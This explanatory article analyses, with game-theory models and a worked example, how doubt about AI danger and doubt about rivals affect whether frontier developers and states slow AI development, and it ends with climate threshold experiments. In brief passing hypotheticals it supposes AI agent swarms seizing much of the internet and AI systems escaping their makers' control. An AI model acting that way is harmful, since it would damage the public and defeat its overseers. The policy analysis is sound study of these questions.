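# Doubt about the danger and doubt about rivals in decisions to slow frontier AI development

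## What are the two uncertainties, and when does each one prevent a slowdown?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to build them. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast these companies improve their models' capabilities, and a pause is a slowdown in which improvement stops completely. The idea of a slowdown has circulated since at least 2023. It became more pressing in 2026 because of still-disputed evidence of self-accelerating AI progress, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up that research further. If this happens fast enough, capabilities could advance faster than the methods for understanding and controlling them.

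*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the position of a frontier developer that suspects the loop has begun. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take one alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two would limit the rate of progress, first through coordination among companies in democratic countries, probably with government help, and then through some coordination with authoritarian governments. Giving evaluators access does not itself slow development, and the limits that would do so all depend on other companies and governments.

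A developer deciding whether to slow down does not know for sure that progress has become self-accelerating and dangerous, and it does not know whether its rivals would slow down if it did. Either uncertainty can keep it racing, but for different reasons, and resolving one may do nothing to resolve the other.

### Where the terms come from

Economists distinguished these two uncertainties while studying coordination games, in which each player's best action depends on what the others do. Bank runs and currency crises are the usual examples. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) states the distinction plainly. Fundamental uncertainty is not knowing the facts that determine everyone's payoffs, which here means whether AI progress is self-accelerating and how dangerous that is. Strategic uncertainty is not knowing what the other players will do, which here means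 whether rival developers and states will slow down.

Strategic uncertainty can remain even when everyone knows all the facts. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, Morris and Shin (2002) borrow an example from the economist Lawrence Summers. Many investors have each lent a borrower $10. Those who stay earn $1 if the borrower remains solvent and lose their $10 if it goes bankrupt, while those who withdraw today break even. Everyone knows these terms, but an investor should stay only if the chance of solvency is at least 10 in 11, and that chance depends on what the other investors do. Summers expected a run if a single withdrawal would bankrupt the borrower, and thought staying would be a much more stable outcome if a third of the investors could leave without harm.

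For Morris and Shin, strategic uncertainty therefore includes doubt about what others believe, and about what they believe others believe. Common knowledge would remove this doubt at every level. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requires much more than everyone having read the same report.

The two uncertainties also increase each other. A standard model of this comes from a two-player investment game, which Morris and Shin (2000) credit to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in *Global Games*. Investing pays θ if both players invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays nothing. Whatever the other player does, investing is the better choice if θ is above 1, and staying out is better if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, each player wants to do what the other does.

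Awaya and Krishna give one player perfect knowledge of θ and the other very little. Let θ be −1, 0.8 or 2 with equal probability (their argument works for any middle value between a half and one). The second player sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is 0.8. The second player invests on a good signal and stays out on a bad one. When θ is 0.8, the informed player knows everything about the payoffs but still has to guess which signal the other player saw. Investing is still worthwhile for the informed player, with an average payoff of 0.3, but the badly informed player averages 0.4 in the same state. Awaya and Krishna argue that one player's ignorance of the facts leaves the other player uncertain about what will happen. A developer with excellent measurements of its own acceleration is in the informed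 player's position if its rivals have poor ones.

In economics, "fundamental uncertainty" has an older meaning. *Fundamental uncertainty and ambiguity* (Dequech 2000) reserves the phrase for cases in which the missing information does not exist yet, because the future is still to be created. It contrasts this with ambiguity, where the information exists but the decision-maker lacks it, like the colours of the balls in a closed urn. The sense used here concerns payoffs and does not imply that anything is unmeasurable. Whether AI research is speeding up is like the contents of the urn, since someone with enough access could find out. The point at which it becomes dangerous is less like that, because it depends partly on safety methods that nobody has invented.

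### What a developer does not know

The most basic doubt about the danger is whether acceleration is happening at all. AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up the company's research very much if something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, limits how fast that research can go.

A developer may accept that progress is accelerating without knowing at what level of activity catastrophe sets in. This is called threshold uncertainty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a threshold. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a steady rate. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both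 firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk per unit of time never falls, and may rise, as that firm moves further above the threshold. Both firms in the model can see where the threshold is, although real developers cannot.

Impact uncertainty is doubt about how bad the catastrophe would be if it happened. Amodei's nearer-term worry is that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others worry about human extinction. These outcomes differ by so many orders of magnitude that two people who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can reasonably disagree about what to do.

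Doubt about rivals covers their capabilities, intentions and conduct. A developer can use the models its rivals sell but cannot see the ones they keep in-house. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to this case by letting a firm's internal progress stay hidden for a fixed time. They show that joint restraint is harder to sustain in the extended model, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before the other can respond. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conjecture that more uncertainty about how far ahead or behind one is would have the opposite effect and leave more room for a moratorium, but they leave this to future work. The two claims may both be right, because the ability to hide a breach differs from doubt about the starting gap.

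Intentions, such as whether a rival would slow if it believed that others would, are harder to observe than capabilities. Most of the evidence is cheap talk, meaning statements of intention that are easy to make and bind no one. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's September proposal, but someone who wanted only to look responsible would have done the same. Rivals' conduct is often hard to judge because of the detection lag, which is the time between a rival's stopping and others learning that it has stopped. During that time, others can't tell whether the rival has kept its word.

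### A worked example

A small example shows how the two doubts combine. It is an original illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary: they estimate nothing. Two identical developers each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to slow. Six quantities matter to each of them:

- q, the probability that acceleration is dangerous;
- L, the loss to both developers if it is dangerous and anyone races;
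- g, the gain from racing while the rival slows;
- d, the cost to each of a joint delay;
- c, the cost of slowing alone, in lost revenue and lost position;
- t, the probability that the rival slows.

The number q combines two of the doubts about danger. Someone who thinks acceleration 80% likely, and thinks it 50% likely to be dangerous if it is happening, has a q of 0.4. Doubt about the size of the harm goes into L. Measured against a world in which both race and nothing goes wrong, one developer's payoffs are these:

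| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | −d | −c − qL |
| Race | g − qL | −qL |

Weighting each column by its probability, slowing yields −td − (1 − t)(c + qL) and racing yields tg − qL. The first minus the second is

t(qL − g − d) − (1 − t)c.

Slowing is the better choice when this is positive. The second part can only count against slowing. The first part counts in favour of it only if qL exceeds g + d, in other words only if the expected loss outweighs what the developer would gain by racing past a rival that has slowed. If qL falls short of that, no value of t helps. If it exceeds g + d, rearranging gives the condition

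t ≥ c / (c + qL − g − d).

The right-hand side is the required trust: the lowest probability that the rival will slow at which slowing is one's own better choice.

Now let L = 100, g = 15, d = 5 and c = 20. The sum g + d is 20, so below q = 0.20 no amount of trust suffices. Above it the required trust falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

| q | Both race | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Required trust |
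|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −3 | −5 | 12 | −23 | none suffices |
| 0.1 | −10 | −5 | 5 | −30 | none suffices |
| 0.3 | −30 | −5 | −15 | −50 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | −60 | −5 | −45 | −80 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −100 | −5 | −85 | −120 | 0.20 |

The last row shows that even a developer that is certain of the danger needs a one-in-five chance that its rival will slow. If the rival races, the developer loses 20 by slowing and, by assumption, prevents nothing.

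The table can also be used to find the binding uncertainty, which is the one whose removal, with all else unchanged, would change the decision from racing to slowing. A developer with q = 0.15 that is 90% sure its rival would slow is held back by doubt about the danger. Making it certain of the rival changes nothing, because no level of trust is enough at that q, but proof that the danger is real would lower the required trust to 0.20, and the developer would slow. For a developer with q = 0.6 that gives its rival a 15% chance of slowing, the doubt about the rival binds. Proof of danger would leave it racing, since 0.15 is still below 0.20, while a reliable assurance about the rival would make it slow. In the middle of the table, removing either doubt can be enough, and a developer with low values of both q and t may need both removed. Information can also favor racing, as when a developer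 learns that there is no danger. It takes a further calculation to find how much each kind of information is worth before anyone knows the answer.

The values of q and t are linked, because the rival is making the same calculation. If it faces the same stakes and its own estimate of q is below 0.20, it will race whatever it expects of others. So t can be no higher than the probability that the rival's estimate is above 0.20. A developer with q = 0.6 that sees only a 25% chance of this cannot reach the required trust of 0.33, however sincere the rival may be. As in Awaya and Krishna's mechanism, the rival's possible doubt about the danger gives this developer reason to doubt the rival.

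The results depend heavily on the numbers. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, so that L = 1,000, the probability of danger below which no amount of trust justifies a slowdown drops from q = 0.20 to q = 0.02. Someone who has extinction in mind may therefore think a small probability is enough. But people who dread the catastrophe often dread losing the race as well. If c, the harm from losing the race, rises from 20 to 100 and the other numbers keep their original values, the required trust rises from 0.33 to 0.71 at q = 0.6, and from 0.20 to 0.56 at q = 1.

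### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Much of the argument over whether rivals can slow together is about which of two games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both slowed than if both raced. In a coordination game, each player prefers to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races.

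The first picture, the prisoner's dilemma, is the familiar one. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the reasoning it attacks as: if we do not build it, they will, and that would be worse. Abraham, Kavner and Moon put the diagnosis in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) defend the second picture, which they call a trust dilemma, in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the premise, held by those who want the United States to race, that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that anything that powerful would also be ruinous if its makers lost control of it, would tempt rivals to attack before it was finished, and would concentrate power dangerously at home. A state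 that accepts the premise should therefore want to hold back as long as its rival does.

In the worked example, each side is right for some values of q. Below q = 0.05 there is no dilemma, because the loss from a joint delay exceeds the expected harm and both developers do better if both race. Between 0.05 and 0.20 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 0.1, for instance, both developers prefer slowing together (−5) to racing together (−10), but each does better still by racing alone (+5). Above 0.20, a developer no longer gains by racing past a rival that has slowed. At q = 0.6, doing so gives −45, against −5 for slowing too. Part of the apparent disagreement over game theory is therefore a disagreement over how dangerous AI is.

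Katzke and Futerman argue that a non-negligible probability of disaster is enough to make both states prefer not to build superintelligence, and that even if this preference is mild, each state will hold back if it believes the other will. They pass somewhat quickly over intermediate levels of danger. At q = 0.1, the developers mildly prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but neither holds back. The argument works only if the danger outweighs the prize for racing alone, and those who believe in a decisive military advantage think that prize is very large.

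An agreement to slow is easier to sustain in a coordination game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it can hold without anyone having to punish a breach. But both developers may still race, since at q = 1 that outcome is as stable as both slowing. If each gives the other less than a 20% chance of slowing, both race and get a payoff of −100 when −5 was available, though neither has reasoned incorrectly. Confidence in the danger removes the motive to exploit a rival's restraint, but it doesn't remove the fear of being the only one to slow.

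Katzke and Futerman give an example in which that fear decides the matter. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, which it considers equally ruinous, so it builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. With those payoffs, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. Katzke and Futerman expect this threshold to fall as the gap in value between joint restraint and a joint race widens, and the formula above gives the same result. Verification therefore need not be perfect, but how imperfect it can be depends on c, and the 90% figure assumes that losing to China is as bad as losing control.

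In the example, each developer chooses once and cannot respond to a rival's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any moment, and the threat of a future joint race can give them a reason to hold back now. Their results still resemble the example's at low and intermediate hazard. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both racing and what they call pacing are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other. At high hazard, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not, a result that the example doesn't produce.

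### When slowing alone pays

That third range is missing because of the assumption that a single racing developer exposes everyone to the whole risk. Suppose instead that a developer that slows alone removes a share k of the risk. Slowing beside a racing rival now yields −c − (1 − k)qL, while racing beside it still yields −qL, so slowing is better once kqL exceeds c. With k = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, this requires q to be above 0.67. Above that point, the required trust is zero, and doubt about the rival cannot block a slowdown.

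If the rival's slowing also removes 30% of the risk by itself, racing while the rival slows becomes safer, and the level of q at which joint restraint can hold rises from 0.20 to about 0.29. With a much larger k, such as 0.7, and q = 0.5, each developer should slow if the other races and race if the other slows, so each would prefer that the other slow. Game theorists call this game chicken, and in it an assurance that the rival will slow is a reason to race.

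Roussel and colleagues reach a similar pair of cut-offs for states. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, or pause. A state pauses if its rival pauses when the cost of catastrophe is above the first cut-off, and pauses even if its rival races when the cost is above the second. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the model's uncertainty parameter at 0.1, their formulas put the cut-offs at about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning safely. They call the region between the two Trust, and it is a coordination game. A state that pauses can still win in their model, which is an odd property for a moratorium. At these settings it wins with a probability of about 18%, and always safely, so k is about 0.18. This is why the cost of catastrophe must be so high to justify pausing alone.

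Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues read the parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that this doubt favours restraint. In their formulas, though, one of the two states always wins, so the parameter looks more like a measure of how weakly a lead in capability determines who wins. On either reading, some doubts about the facts make slowing easier, because they make the prize for racing less certain.

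In practice, the size of k depends on who is slowing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk comes from the most capable system. If the leading firm stops, the frontier stops until the follower catches up, so the leader can halt the frontier for a while without anyone's cooperation, whereas the risk does not change if the follower stops. This pattern appears in their pacing equilibrium, where a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then waits.

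*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the same effect for two rival countries. In its simulation, the chance of global catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed, 27% if both pause for 12 months while continuing safety research, and 29% if only the leading country does so. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a year's joint pause by pausing alone, assuming that the first country to arrive ends the race. But the follower overtakes after 12 months, so only a joint pause can last longer. These results come from one model under one set of assumptions, and a country that is behind, or only a few weeks ahead, would not have the same opportunity to pause alone.

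The size of k also affects whether a promise to stop makes sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In the original example, no developer facing a rival certain to race would keep such a promise, at any value of q, because stopping costs c and does not reduce the risk. The promise makes sense for a leader whose own restraint removes a fair share of the risk, or for a company that minds causing a disaster as well as suffering one. Neither the example nor Fudenberg and Koh's model of profit-maximising firms includes that second motive.

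## Would certainty about the danger be enough to stop a race?

Suppose every developer and government agreed on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and the danger turned out to be serious. That would remove fundamental uncertainty, but none of them would know whether the others would slow down. Some formal models predict that a great enough danger would then stop the race, one predicts that the race would continue or even speed up, and most make the result depend on trust. The payoffs in these models are similar, and the predictions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what a player expects its rival to do while it holds back.

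### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues give the most hopeful answer. They model two states that choose between racing and pausing, and four quantities determine the choice. The capability gap measures how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. An earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow the cost to exceed that value. Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

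Roussel and colleagues use expert surveys to set the chance of catastrophe after a racing state wins at 15%. In the largest survey, which covered more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Such surveys measure the overall danger of advanced AI, but the figure in the model should include only the danger that a pause would remove, which could be much smaller.

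In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with the uncertainty parameter at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning safely if both pause, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but its victory then carries the 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, racing yields 0.57, which is better than pausing. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, racing yields only 0.33, so a state whose rival pauses does better to pause too, even without a treaty or penalty.

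Their formulas produce four possible outcomes, which they call Preemption (both race), Trust (both race or both pause, depending on what each expects), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The table gives the cost of catastrophe at which each occurs, as a multiple of the value of winning safely:

| Leader's chance of winning at equal speed | Both race | Trust decides | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
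|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 75% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Certainty about the danger is enough only in the last column. Between equal states, this takes a catastrophe almost nine times as bad as winning is good. With a dominant leader it takes much less, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower doesn't have to fear being the only one to stop. If the catastrophe is less bad, the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution by racing, which raises its own chance of winning from 10% to 33%. A smaller prize also helps. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, the two cut-offs for equal states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

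These cut-offs are low partly because a state that pauses can still win safely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead assumes that under a moratorium neither side builds the AI and neither gains anything. At a 15% risk of doom, joint restraint holds only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The required ratio is nine at a 10% risk and 99 at a 1% risk. This ratio does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, so fear of losing cannot turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, though it increases the trust each side needs in the other.

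### Certainty that superintelligence can be built

Roussel and colleagues think certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing because it makes a frontrunner confident and a laggard desperate, whereas doubt leaves both unsure that racing would succeed. In their formulas, racing adds a fixed boost to capability, which matters more when the uncertainty parameter is low. If two states are equally capable and only one races, it wins 68% of the time when the parameter is 0.2, 82% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.05. Across those values, the harm a catastrophe must do to justify pausing while a rival races rises from 2.2 to 8.9 to 53, but the threshold for pausing together never exceeds about 2.3. Between the two thresholds, pausing makes sense only for a state that trusts its rival to pause too, and the main effect of less uncertainty is to widen that range.

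The model leaves out the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence. If nobody can, racing brings neither the prize nor the catastrophe, so adding this possibility reduces the chance of each by the same proportion and does not change any cut-off. Doubt about feasibility would matter only if racing or pausing had a downside even when superintelligence is impossible. Pausing does, because it means losing revenue. A company that doubts superintelligence is possible has less reason to accept that loss, so the doubt would favour racing.

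The claim is more convincing when applied to acceleration. Clear evidence that AI progress is self-accelerating might persuade a developer that the danger is real, which favours slowing, but also that a lead of a few months would settle the contest, which favours racing.

### Why a shared catastrophe can drop out of the decision

The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Roussel and colleagues. Investment theory recommends waiting when an investment is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this with a model, revised in May 2026, in which two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. It has five quantities:

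- V, the value of AGI that turns out to be safe;
- π, the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research;
- I, the investment that deployment requires;
- D, the harm to each player if it is not safe;
- S, the share of the benefits that goes to the player who comes second.

The player who deploys first gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

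The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a player who waits suffers just as much from the rival's failure. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the harm D and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose V = 30, I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. If D is 100, deploying first yields −6 and deploying second yields −20. If D is 1,000, the figures are −186 and −200. Deploying first is better by 14 in both cases, although both outcomes are far worse when D is 1,000.

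Going first beats coming second once V exceeds 12.5, whatever D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds a higher threshold, which is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. Tan's suicide region lies between these two thresholds, where players deploy at an expected loss because they would lose more by letting the rival go first. Increasing D raises only the upper threshold, so in the model a worse catastrophe doesn't change whether players deploy, but they deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of V.

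With a small change in beliefs, the prospect of a worse catastrophe can speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then also reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 if D is 100 and 100 if D is 1,000. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium. With D at 100, it lowers the value at which deploying first is worthwhile from 12.5 to zero. The developers most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also think they are the most careful. By the same reasoning, a developer that thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let the rival go first.

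Tan expects warning shots, meaning serious but survivable AI disasters, to fail for the same reason. If an AI trading agent set off a financial crash, both players might raise their estimates of D, but D does not affect who wants to go first. Only a disaster that led governments to change the payoffs would help, for instance by making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit.

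This argument covers only impact uncertainty. A warning shot could also show that AI systems are less likely to be safe than people thought. That would lower π, the probability that a system is safe, which does not cancel because an unsafe system wins no prize. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the value of V above which going first is worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to about 33. With V at 30, neither player would then deploy. A fall to 0.5 would not be enough, so under Tan's own formula a warning could stop the race, but it would have to be severe.

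### The option of waiting together

Tan compares going first with coming second but omits the case where neither player deploys, which is worth zero because nobody gains or loses anything. With D at 100, deploying first yields −6, so a player who is confident that the rival will wait should wait too, which makes the suicide region a coordination game.

Once both players have the option to wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. The required trust is then 54% when D is 100, but only about 4% when D is 1,000. Making the catastrophe ten times worse leaves the gap between first and second place unchanged, but it makes waiting worthwhile even when the rival is unlikely to wait.

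Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a side that does not strike first survives as long as the other doesn't strike either, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan's formula for this case also gives the upper limit of the suicide region when the winner takes everything. Deterrence fails in the AGI model because Tan assumes that holding back leaves the rival free to go ahead. Tan also thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work, because they don't change the payoffs. In a coordination game, however, an agreement can succeed by changing what each side expects of the other.

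Abraham and colleagues include both possibilities in one model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will build AGI. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. When only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability x, which is below a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

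(0.5 − x)(A − B)

is greater than the shared cost, and a coordination game if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is 16.

If the rival accelerates, a country bears the shared loss whatever it does, so the loss cancels out of the comparison, as in Tan's model, and accelerating is better by 16. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the loss occurs only if the country itself accelerates, so it counts in full against accelerating. Tan's result therefore matches only the case where the rival accelerates. Restraint in this game is also milder than a moratorium, since both countries keep developing AGI at the baseline pace.

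In a second version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Learning that AGI is close, perhaps from evidence of self-accelerating progress, then encourages restraint only if the danger already outweighs the prize. Suppose the shared cost is 20, so that restraint is better by 4 in the final contest, but accelerating past a restrained rival earns an extra 1 in every round before AGI. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, a country can expect 19 such rounds and does better to accelerate, but if the chance is 50%, it can expect only one and does better to show restraint. If the shared cost is 10, however, racing is better by 6 in the final contest, and a nearer AGI removes whatever reason the earlier rounds gave for patience.

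Cumulative risks can also favour cooperation in the games that Root (2026) analyses in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. These risks include misalignment (a system's failure to pursue the goals its makers intended), misuse, and the spread of AGI to more actors.

### What winning is worth

In every one of these models, a smaller prize makes restraint easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that would-be racers overestimate the prize. They start from the payoffs that racers seem to have in mind and change them in three steps. Only the order of their numbers matters, but taken literally they also imply a required trust:

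| Change made | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | none suffices |
| Racing brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | none suffices |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

In this sequence, the prisoner's dilemma remains after the danger is added and ends when doubt about the prize is added. But this result depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtracting the danger only when both sides race. If racing alone is also dangerous, as in the other models, subtracting one point there ends the dilemma at once.

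They argue that the prize, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, may require a very long lead. An AI system that could overwhelm today's rivals might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly less advanced. They also argue that leads are hard to keep, because spies can steal a model and competitors can train their own models on its outputs. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where a determined state could still break in. A state that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

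An intelligence explosion, a very fast form of self-accelerating progress, could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone caught up, which would be a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result, in which case nobody wins. This answer is convincing only to someone who already thinks control is difficult. A developer confident in its safety methods could take the same evidence of acceleration mainly as a sign that winning would be more valuable.

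*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the opposite judgement in its prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that states value relative capability above absolute safety because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Proof that a catastrophe was close would undermine that reason for putting capability first. Anyone who would still rather risk everyone's ruin than fall behind is in a prisoner's dilemma that no evidence about AI would change.

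Rivals could also deliberately reduce the prize for winning by agreeing to share the benefits. In Tan's model with D at 100, guaranteeing the second player 40% of the benefits raises the value at which going first is worthwhile from 12.5 to 62.5. Deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two players together at 62.5. With an equal split, neither player has any reason to hurry. But the winner would have to keep the promise after gaining the power to break it.

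### Where each model fits

Tan's conclusion depends on the rival going ahead regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do about such a rival, because they consider this case unrealistic. They argue that no actor is certain to race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In July 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, pointing to modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the free release of many leading models.

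By October 2026, the evidence about the two leading countries was uneven. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision-maker who reasons as Tan's players do is assuming that China is bent on racing, which would make racing necessary if it were true.

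Whether a joint stop is possible depends partly on what each side can see of the other. Tan thinks much of the haste comes from not knowing how close the rival is, and that monitoring would help while the rival was far from success. A leader that could verify that its rival was still far from success would compare deploying with waiting, rather than with coming second. In the numerical example, deploying would be worth −6 and waiting zero, so the leader would wait.

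Tan expects monitoring to have the opposite effect near the end of a race. A lagging player that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. Tan calls this breakout, and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing to prevent it. Both predictions go beyond Tan's equations, which assume the players already know each other's position. Breakout also requires the lagging player to have a system it could deploy. A state without one might attack instead, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

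Tan's model therefore fits best when two players have systems almost ready to deploy, the first to deploy keeps the whole prize, and neither can hold the other to a promise. It also fits a developer whose rival doesn't believe in the danger, since the two then share no certainty about it. The model of Roussel and colleagues fits an earlier decision, such as whether two governments of similar strength should let their companies continue towards superintelligence. Their case in which only the leader pauses describes a cautious developer well ahead of a reckless one.

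Abraham and colleagues describe the long period before that, when each new model earns money and developers choose how much safety work to give up for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is strongest when followers can copy the leader within months, and weakest if one company's internal models are getting further ahead of its rivals'. The same two rivals could pass through several of these situations. They would find it easiest to agree to stop together while neither had anything ready to deploy, but the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest then.

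## What happens in experiments when people do not know where the danger lies?

Most models of an AI race give the players a fixed chance of catastrophe. A developer might instead believe that going too far will cause a catastrophe, but not know how far is too far. Economists and psychologists have studied this situation in the laboratory, mostly with climate change games in which a group must jointly pay enough to avoid a tipping point. Experimenters can vary uncertainty about where the tipping point lies (threshold uncertainty) separately from uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be (impact uncertainty), and the two have very different effects on cooperation.

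### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each player had €11, enough to buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and could put any number of them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum, which represented a catastrophe. A separate payment of €20 ensured that nobody ended up owing money.

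Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw these figures and knew that they were not binding. The players then chose their contributions simultaneously, and only once.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. A spinning wheel on the screen determined any random values after the players had contributed.

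| Threshold | Loss | Mean proposal | Mean total pledged | Mean total contributed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had given far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, and it occurred in all four when the wheel was spun. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged slightly more than those who did, but contributed only about half as much. About four in five of them gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of players who knew the threshold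 gave at least what they had pledged.

The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players contribute 15 chips each. The tenth player could save €5.25 by contributing nothing, but would then lose €15 in the resulting catastrophe. Each player can trust the others because any of them would lose by cheating. This is a coordination game, since a player who expected the others to give nothing would give nothing too.

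If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, no single chip is likely to decide the outcome. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and the €0.05 bonus brings the total to €0.20. The group's cheap chips run out at 100, so each further chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from each of these chips, but the player who pays for it gets back only €0.20.

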